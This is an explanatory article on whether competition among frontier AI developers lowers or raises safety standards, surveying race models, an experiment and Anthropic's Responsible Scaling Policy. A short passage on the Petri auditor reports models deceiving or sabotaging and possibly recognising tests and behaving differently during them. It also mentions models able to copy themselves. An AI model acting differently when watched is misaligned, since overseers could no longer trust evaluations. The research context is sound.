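# Whether commercial competition undermines or supports AI safety standards

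## The dispute and the market in which it arises

An AI safety standard is the level of testing, safeguards, security and disclosure that AI developers meet in practice, by choice or because the law requires it. The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models largely determine that level. These frontier developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, researchers, investors and government contracts. People who follow the industry disagree about whether this competition undermines or supports safety standards.

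One camp expects a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety work because it expects its rivals to do the same. The other camp thinks a race to the top is possible, in which a company's safer practice wins it staff, customers or reputation, and rivals copy it. Few people hold either view without qualification. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a leading advocate of the race to the top, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom.

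The question is hard because one company can both support and undermine safety standards. A developer's example carries more weight if its models are among the best, but building such models gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company pulls others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks the tradeoff is poor because Anthropic draws its rivals into both the safety race and the capabilities race, and its idea of "the top" is still far too low. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives and adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

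The worry that competition would weaken AI safety predates the products now competing. In 2017, researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, the fifth of which states that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". A year later OpenAI's charter made a more specific promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter doesn't specify which projects would qualify or how anyone would measure closeness. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam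 Altman, left the promise out of a newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), and wrote instead that OpenAI expects there will be periods when it works with other developers to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 on the thesis that powerful AI was coming anyway and that a company competing on safety would lead its rivals to raise their standards.

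### Who sells and who buys

Frontier developers sell access to their models, either directly to users or to companies that build products on them. Two smaller groups of sellers have formed around these developers. Third-party evaluators, such as the research group METR, test the models or review the developers' safety practices. Safety vendors sell tools and services meant to make AI systems safer, such as monitoring software, insurance, or adversarial testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weak points.

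Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that individuals, companies and public institutions all buy AI. These buyers do not all want the same thing from it. A bank is accountable for what its chatbot tells customers. A government may want fewer restrictions. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that OpenAI signed a defence deal after Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US government unfettered military use of its AI. Developers are also natural customers for safety vendors, and they decide how much access an evaluator gets, so the evaluator depends on the company it is examining.

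None of these buyers can easily tell how safe a model is. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, compare the problem to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Developers know what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, they keep much of this private.

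### Who benefits from safety work

In practice, a safety standard consists of fairly routine work. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and red teams simulate attacks on it. After release, other staff monitor for misuse, close abusive accounts and report the results publicly. Several developers also publish a safety framework, a policy specifying which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework describes what a company intends to do, and the company can do less or more than that.

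Some AI safety work is a private good, meaning that the buyer gets the benefit and will pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has reason to pay for a safer model or to train the model further itself. In Tsoy's mathematical model, competition between such agencies generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The developer that supplies the AI model may still spend too little, because it captures only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks, which are the risks that most worry people on both sides of this dispute.

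Other safety work deals with an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so that the price does not reflect it. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The user gets the picture and the company gets its fee, but the harm falls on the classmate, who had no part in the transaction.

Safety features that protect customers often protect other people too. Askell and colleagues observe that faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car, so a driver who pays for good brakes out of self-interest also protects strangers. A model that reliably follows instructions may protect strangers in the same way. Self-interest works against a safeguard that stops a customer from getting help with a weapon, because that customer would pay to have it removed.

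An accident at one AI developer can harm its competitors. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls such an event an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. Every developer therefore has an interest in its rivals' caution, and the developer responsible for an accident would bear only part of the harm to the industry.

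How much a company will do for safety unprompted depends on the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up in speed, money or performance by making its system safer. Askell and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that has to keep below a set speed and a company that turns down revenue by refusing to build a facial recognition system. The tax is negative where safety work makes the product more valuable. Amodei has argued that this is Anthropic's situation, because businesses want models that they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Anthropic was more guarded in the prospectus for its share offering, where it described the returns on safety investment as unclear but stated a belief that "the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). Wang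 and Soni also cite an earlier disclosure by the company that safety work took up roughly 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July 2026, though one week at one company cannot show whether competition has pushed that share up or down.

### How competition could lower standards

The argument that competition causes a race to the bottom on safety starts with the advantage of being first. The first company to release a new kind of system can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and it gets early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. Anthropic's prospectus supports this. According to the company, new models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue, and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

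Safety work takes time, and a company that holds a model back for another month of tests risks losing market share to one that does not.

Companies also cannot see how careful their rivals are. Launches are public, but hardly anyone outside a company knows which tests its staff skipped. A company that would be willing to match a careful rival has to guess, and if it guesses, even wrongly, that others are cutting corners, it has a reason to cut some too.

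In the account given by Askell and colleagues, one company spends less on safety and moves faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own safety work to catch up. They all end up roughly where they started relative to one another, but with riskier products, and each would have preferred that everyone stay careful. This is a collective action problem. Companies in a price war face one too, but their customers benefit from it.

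The first step in the argument, that a lead in AI is valuable, is the weakest. Askell and colleagues accept that a lead may turn out to be worth little, because latecomers can build on the leader's research and enter the market knowing more about it. If so, speed matters less and the pressure to cut corners eases. Formal race models, which researchers have been building for about a decade, depend on assumptions of this kind. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and market forces have raised minimum safety standards in older industries. On that account, competition itself is less of a problem than how little an AI company pays for the harm it does to others.

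### How competition could raise standards

In a race to the top, a company adopts a safer practice that outsiders can see, such as a published policy or technique. Job candidates, customers or journalists reward the company for it, and rivals adopt the practice too when they notice they are losing out.

Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He reports that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

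This testimony comes from an interested party, and Mowshowitz says it could mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a motive to name a practice Anthropic is proud of, whatever actually decided the choice. The rival then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. But a rival that copies a practice to attract staff has little reason to keep it after finding that it attracts none.

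Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, describes another way competition can support safety, which does not depend on companies copying each other. He argues that the pressure to release new models also creates a strong incentive to build tools that make them behave well. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations to draw out deception, sabotage and other misconduct, which a second model then scores. Over 2025, misbehaviour scores fell sharply even as capabilities rose. Google and OpenAI made significant progress alongside Anthropic, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was "a different story altogether".

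The trend is evidence against the idea that competition must make models behave worse. It is much weaker evidence that competition made them behave better, since xAI was in the same market as the others. Part of the fall may also be due to models becoming more likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Much of the disagreement may come from what outsiders can and cannot observe, so both camps could be correct about different practices at the same company. Competition might improve the published policy and safety report while reducing the days staff spend on tests, which outsiders cannot count. Diplomats have faced the same difficulty. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground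 explosions, which they could not.

### Telling the two apart

There has been little direct evidence of how competition affects AI safety. Studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out, and its warning about competition rested on economic theory and research in other fields. By the 2026 edition, several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there was still little evidence of whether the measures work in the long run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be established in each setting. This means relying on individual cases, which are easy to misread.

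If a developer halves its testing time before a launch, the reason may be a rival's launch, or its managers may never have cared much about testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference, accidents and coordination failures separately from race dynamics among the things that make AI risks worse, and a company with no competitors could be indifferent. The engineers may also have automated the tests, in which case the standard has not fallen.

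Statements from insiders need the same care. Felstead quotes two researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He was complaining about priorities and did not mention competitors. The other researcher said that even a company that wants to be responsible faces others who can cut corners to catch up, and that this "pushes all to speed up". This second remark does describe a race to the bottom, but it is one person's interpretation.

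Copying can make a safety standard look more widely adopted than it is. A rival can publish a safety framework with all the familiar headings but leave out the test result that would stop a release. Existing frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define their thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

Nobody can rerun the industry with one developer in place of several, so no case will be conclusive. Some questions do help to separate the explanations:

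1. Did a cut in safety work follow a rival's move, and does a document or a witness from inside the company connect the two? If so, the case favours the race to the bottom. Timing alone is weak evidence.
2. Did the safer company gain staff, customers or contracts, and could its rivals see the gain? A race to the top needs that reward.
3. Did rivals copy the parts that bind, such as the result that blocks a launch and the outsider who checks it?
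4. Did the practice survive the first occasion on which it cost the company a launch date or a large contract?
5. Would a law, or a government's threat of one, have brought about the same change without any competition?

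## What models and experiments predict about an AI race

Game theorists study races by writing down what each company wants and what it can choose. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which no company would gain by changing only its own choice. These models can show what would have to be true for competition to damage safety, but not what AI companies actually do. A small invented example is enough to show most of the mechanism.

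### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can use a safe method or a fast one. If both use the same method, each wins half the time. If only one uses the fast method, it wins 80% of the time. Whenever a firm using the fast method wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each firm an amount L. The winner keeps the prize even if there is a disaster.

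If a firm's rival stays safe, staying safe too is worth 50 to the firm. Going fast is worth 80 − 0.08L, where L is the loss from a disaster, because the firm has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a tenth of those wins end in disaster. Going fast is therefore the better choice if L is below 375.

If the rival goes fast, a firm that stays safe wins only 20% of the time and still faces an 8% chance that the rival causes a disaster, so staying safe is worth 20 minus 0.08L. Going fast as well is worth 50 minus 0.1L, which makes it the better choice until L reaches 1,500. This limit is four times as high as when the rival stays safe, because the firm's own caution now cuts the chance of disaster only from 10% to 8%.

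If L is below 375, each firm goes fast whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe. If L is above 1,500, both stay safe. Between those values, all-safe and all-fast are both stable, because each firm prefers to do what it expects its rival to do. In that range, a credible way for each firm to verify which method the other is using could be enough to keep both safe, without fines or subsidies. Below 375, verification would not be enough, because a firm would go fast even if it knew its rival was safe.

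Customers can change this. With L at 100, a firm's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 | 12 |
| Firm is fast | 72 | 40 |

A firm gains 22 by choosing speed over safety when its rival is safe, and 28 when its rival is fast. If the market paid more than 28 to any firm that could show it was safe, safety would be the best choice whatever the rival did. This is the simplest form of a race to the top, and it works only if customers keep paying once both firms are safe. If they rewarded a firm only for being safer than its rival, the reward would disappear once the rival became safe too, and speed would again be more profitable.

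### More rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which researchers still cite, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in a disaster worth nothing to anyone. How much a team minds losing depends on "enmity", e. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

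If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth the safety level times the enmity, e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and lowering safety makes each of those wins riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, because a team that will probably lose gains little by making its own unlikely win safe. They take more precautions when enmity is lower or when μ is higher, which means that skill counts for more relative to corner-cutting.

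Surprisingly, more information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. A leader that can see a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. For two teams with maximum enmity and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any team's capability, about 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when all capabilities are public. With five teams, the corresponding figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

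Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats a large field. A bigger limitation of the model is that each team chooses only once, so no team can see a rival cut corners and respond.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why competitors might race despite the danger of advanced AI. Under standard investment theory, companies should wait when a mistake would be costly and hard to reverse, but an AI catastrophe would hit all the competitors whoever caused it. The harm therefore appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares moving now with letting a rival move first. It cancels completely only if the rival would cause the same disaster anyway. In the paper's worked example,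 moving fast against a fast rival still adds risk, though only two percentage points. The paper also focuses on states that see coming second as infinitely bad. A software company that comes second can usually still sell software, so its fear of losing should be weaker.

### Market structure

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. In the model, speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same industry-wide total of resources, a larger share goes to speed and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

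Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they still race, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it. A common rule would free them from a race that no firm can profitably leave on its own.

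Whether restricting computing power would reduce risk depends on the same cutoff. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the money on safety, but in a crowded market it can make AGI riskier. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours having fewer competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

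Additional developers may not always make AI more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier. In its model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. The danger arises when there are two competitors instead of one, but each further player makes the group less reckless. The number of firms has opposite effects in the two papers, which share an author, because the firms choose different things in each model.

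### Waiting for a rival's mistakes

Rivals are a source of pressure in both of Polborn's models, but they can also be a source of information. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that each have a product that may be unsafe. Each company can release its product now, or beta-test it for a period and release it later. Tests catch an unsafe product only some of the time. Releasing a product early reveals to everyone whether it is safe, and a company whose product turns out to be unsafe withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market afterwards. The two products' risks are correlated because developers build on similar methods.

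If tests were perfect, nobody would learn anything from an early release. Because the economists also assume that releasing an untested product loses money on average in the period of release, the companies would jointly earn the most by waiting. Each may still rush to take a larger market share, which is the race to the bottom. The incentive to rush is stronger if the products are alike, because a head start matters most when the rival's product will also turn out to be safe and stay on the market.

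When tests are poor and the companies' products are very similar, each company can learn most about its own product's safety from the other's launch. Each would therefore prefer its rival to go first, and fewer products are released early than would maximise their joint profit. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. As the probability that a product is unsafe rises, the market moves from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry, and then to a point where neither company wants an early release anyway.

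"Insufficient" refers to the companies' profits. Where a catastrophe would do society great harm, the public is usually better off if neither company releases early, and a company that waits to watch its rival then benefits the public. There is also a range with two stable outcomes, one in which both companies wait and one in which both rush. Choi and colleagues attribute rushing in this range to fear of missing out, and the range resembles the middle range of the worked example.

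Making companies pay for harm helps, though the right amount is less than the full damage. A single company's interests match the public's when its liability equals the social harm divided by one plus the consumer benefit, with all three measured in multiples of the company's profit. If the harm is 100 times the profit and consumers gain four times the profit, the right liability is 20 times the profit. The company pays a fifth of the harm because it collects a fifth of the total benefit. With two companies, this liability does not remove the first-mover advantage, so they can still release too early.

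All of this assumes that a company can withdraw its product before the damage spreads. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for an accident that leaves no survivors to learn from it.

### When restraint can hold

Real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other for years, rather than choosing only once or twice. After Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention.

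In one model, two companies each choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than racing speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. This risk rises or stays the same as the gap between that company and the threshold widens. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

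The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onward:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research instead advances at 0.9 of racing speed, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint then becomes possible at much lower levels of danger, because a company that paces gives up less growth when the threshold moves quickly.

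The middle range again matters most for policy. Both companies prefer pacing there, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a leader with a small advantage slows down while its rival races regardless. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start, so it chooses to race.

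The outcome also depends on how advanced the companies' capabilities are at the start. If they are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and accepting too much exposure to disaster. An arrangement that would have held earlier can therefore become impossible.

Hidden progress makes restraint even harder. In an extension of the model, a company sees its rival's internal capability only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its system. A company that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead throughout the delay before its rival responds. At low risk, no amount of transparency produces pacing, while at high risk, pacing can hold despite the secrecy. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside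 the companies could shorten it.

"Low" and "high" here refer to the danger to the companies' profits, because a disaster's only effect in the model is to end the two firms' income. If a disaster would also harm millions of people who hold no shares, the companies could choose to race at a level of risk that is far too high for everyone else.

### How large the effects might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race among three labs during a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab sets aside a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three. A lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against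 a rival by about 2.5.

The labs move faster than they would under a joint plan for two reasons. First, each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds (an externality). Second, the labs are competing for a prize, and a head start lowers the other labs' chances of winning without changing the industry's total prize.

Gan measures both by a hurdle, which is the reduction in hazard a lab demands before it accepts another month of delay. Under a common rule, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate r, 0.25%. For a racing lab, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the externality and 7.5 from the contest.

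| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The share of the extra danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the calculation removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the externality closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. The two causes amplify each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger finds any advantage of speed more attractive. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average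 drops to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

These percentages are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose κ to make that the stable outcome. The contest's share is therefore whatever discounting and the externality could not explain. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or full-speed risk is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

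The comparisons between policies are more useful. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Extra safety work also loses part of its effect because labs respond by racing harder. When every lab must raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share.

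Gan finds that labs could reach the common pace without any limit on speed if they all published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Real open-source releases fall well short of this because labs publish late and withhold some work.

### People playing the race

Equilibrium models assume players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the role of the companies. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

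Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The winner of the race received 100 points, worth £2, which the players split if they tied. Only a player who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

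From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the early results. A separate test of appetite for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe more than half the time, which the theory did not predict. Among the four simple strategies the researchers analysed, the only stable one at that level is to start with Safe and then copy the rival, and two players following it would never choose Unsafe. This mismatch is a reason not to treat equilibrium models as forecasts.

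In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, players had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 70% chance. Part of this difference may arise because some pairs were reckless throughout. In a model that gives each pair its own baseline, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and this result was not quite statistically significant.

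The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and only in the version of the analysis that accounts for first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

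Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. It also left out harm to bystanders and the customers and regulators who might reward or punish a real company. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, and 44% of those in the main analysis came from South Africa. Still, copying a rival's last move is what we would expect in the middle range of the worked example, where each side's best choice depends on the other's.

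### Why the predictions differ

The models' predictions differ most on transparency. Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues but makes restraint easier in the one by Fudenberg and Koh. Timing explains most of the difference. In a single all-or-nothing contest, a leader who learns that a rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. In a long contest, the same knowledge lets a company punish a rival that races ahead, and the prospect of punishment restrains both. What outsiders reveal also matters. The worked example depends on verifying how careful a rival is, which is different from publishing how capable its models are.

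Sources also disagree about whether one firm's restraint slows its rivals. UChicago Harris reports that a firm that credibly commits to going slower should cause its rivals to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals respond only partially, and that a small act of restraint can make them speed up if the prize for winning is modest compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. A company that hopes to raise standards by its own conduct might therefore influence rivals somewhat with a public promise, but the promise is a weak substitute for a rule that covers them.

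A larger gap in the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh and Gan is that nobody pays extra for a safer product. A race to the top cannot occur in these models, so their pessimistic results are not evidence against one. In Tsoy's model, customers notice failures, and competition raises safety spending. Pessimistic results can also depend on other simplifications. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, begins with two equally matched players who divide their resources between safety and capabilities and end up in a race to cut safety. The post then identifies the unrealistic assumptions behind that result and drops some of them to show that the incentives need not always be so bad.

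Several of the assumptions that divide the models are open to checking:

| Assumption | Its effect in the models | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A lead is valuable and lasts | Makes speed pay | Whether customers stay when a rival releases a better model |
| Safety work delays release | Creates the tradeoff between speed and safety | Time spent on tests, and launches that companies postponed |
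| Rivals can respond in time | Makes restraint possible | The gap between internal progress and public release |
| Buyers reward visible safety | Makes caution pay | Contracts won or lost over safety practices |
| Developers can learn from a rival's failure | Makes waiting attractive | Whether companies change their plans after another's accident |

The size of the possible loss is harder to estimate. In the worked example, two firms can sustain safety without a market reward only if a disaster would cost each of them nearly four times the prize. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so one with a small existing business and an enormous prize to win may never face a loss that large, however much it could harm other people, though an established company with more to lose might. The probability of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate, and in Gan's model, changing it from 75% to 25% reverses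 which force matters more.

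## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, copied and then loosened

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from a frontier developer. It is a good test of the race to the top because rivals could read it and decide whether to copy it. Many published similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its policy, citing its competitors as one reason.

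### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy dealt only with catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as cases where an AI model directly causes devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and where the devastation would not have happened without the model. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs.

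| Level | What a model at this level can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but adds little to what a search engine offers or is too unreliable to be useful | Training to refuse harmful requests, filters, basic security |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Security that most hackers outside governments could not beat, and tests in which experts try and fail to get dangerous help |
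| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined in 2023 | Left undefined in 2023 |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It had to have the stronger security in place before training an ASL-3 model, since a thief could misuse even an unreleased model. It also had to have the protections against misuse in place before releasing one. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and it said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

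A promise like this depends on noticing in time that a model has become dangerous. Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The tests were supposed to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, they would trigger at 1. A model just short of that would be tested again before it reached 4.

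These rules took almost no account of what rivals did. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and it excluded other companies' models from that baseline, explicitly to avoid a race to the bottom. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In the worked example from the previous section, this is like a firm promising to use the safe method whatever its rival does, even when the fast method pays better.

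Anthropic could still change the policy, but this required a board vote after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

### How one company was supposed to pull up the rest

Amodei describes several ways a careful company can make the industry safer. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Talented people are attracted by its responsible practices, which pushes other employers to adopt similar ones. Its published analyses of risk help the public and governments oversee the industry. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it comes from the separate choices of many job candidates, customers and journalists, and he thinks this is why people underestimate it.

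Only some of this depends on competition. A rival might adopt a published technique just because it works, as companies did with many machine learning ideas unrelated to safety. The recruits who tell a rival why they turned it down are a better example of a race to the top, because the rival changes its behaviour to stop losing people.

Amodei adds that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that is not in the lead. This makes it harder to argue that the good Anthropic does by raising rivals' standards outweighs the harm of speeding up the field. If a company slightly behind the frontier could have much of the same influence, the case for leading depends on how much extra influence the lead brings, which Amodei does not estimate. His evidence is Anthropic's record, including the revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" that he says it has given up for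 its mission.

Anthropic (2026) later gave four aims for the RSP. It wanted to encourage other companies to write similar policies, and to make its own staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It hoped that a model reaching a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments that the risk was real. It also expected the safeguards for the highest levels to be too hard for one company, but expected governments to be helping by then.

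### How the idea spread

OpenAI responded within three months, publishing its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic later wrote that both had followed within "a few months", which is fair for OpenAI but generous for DeepMind.

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks.

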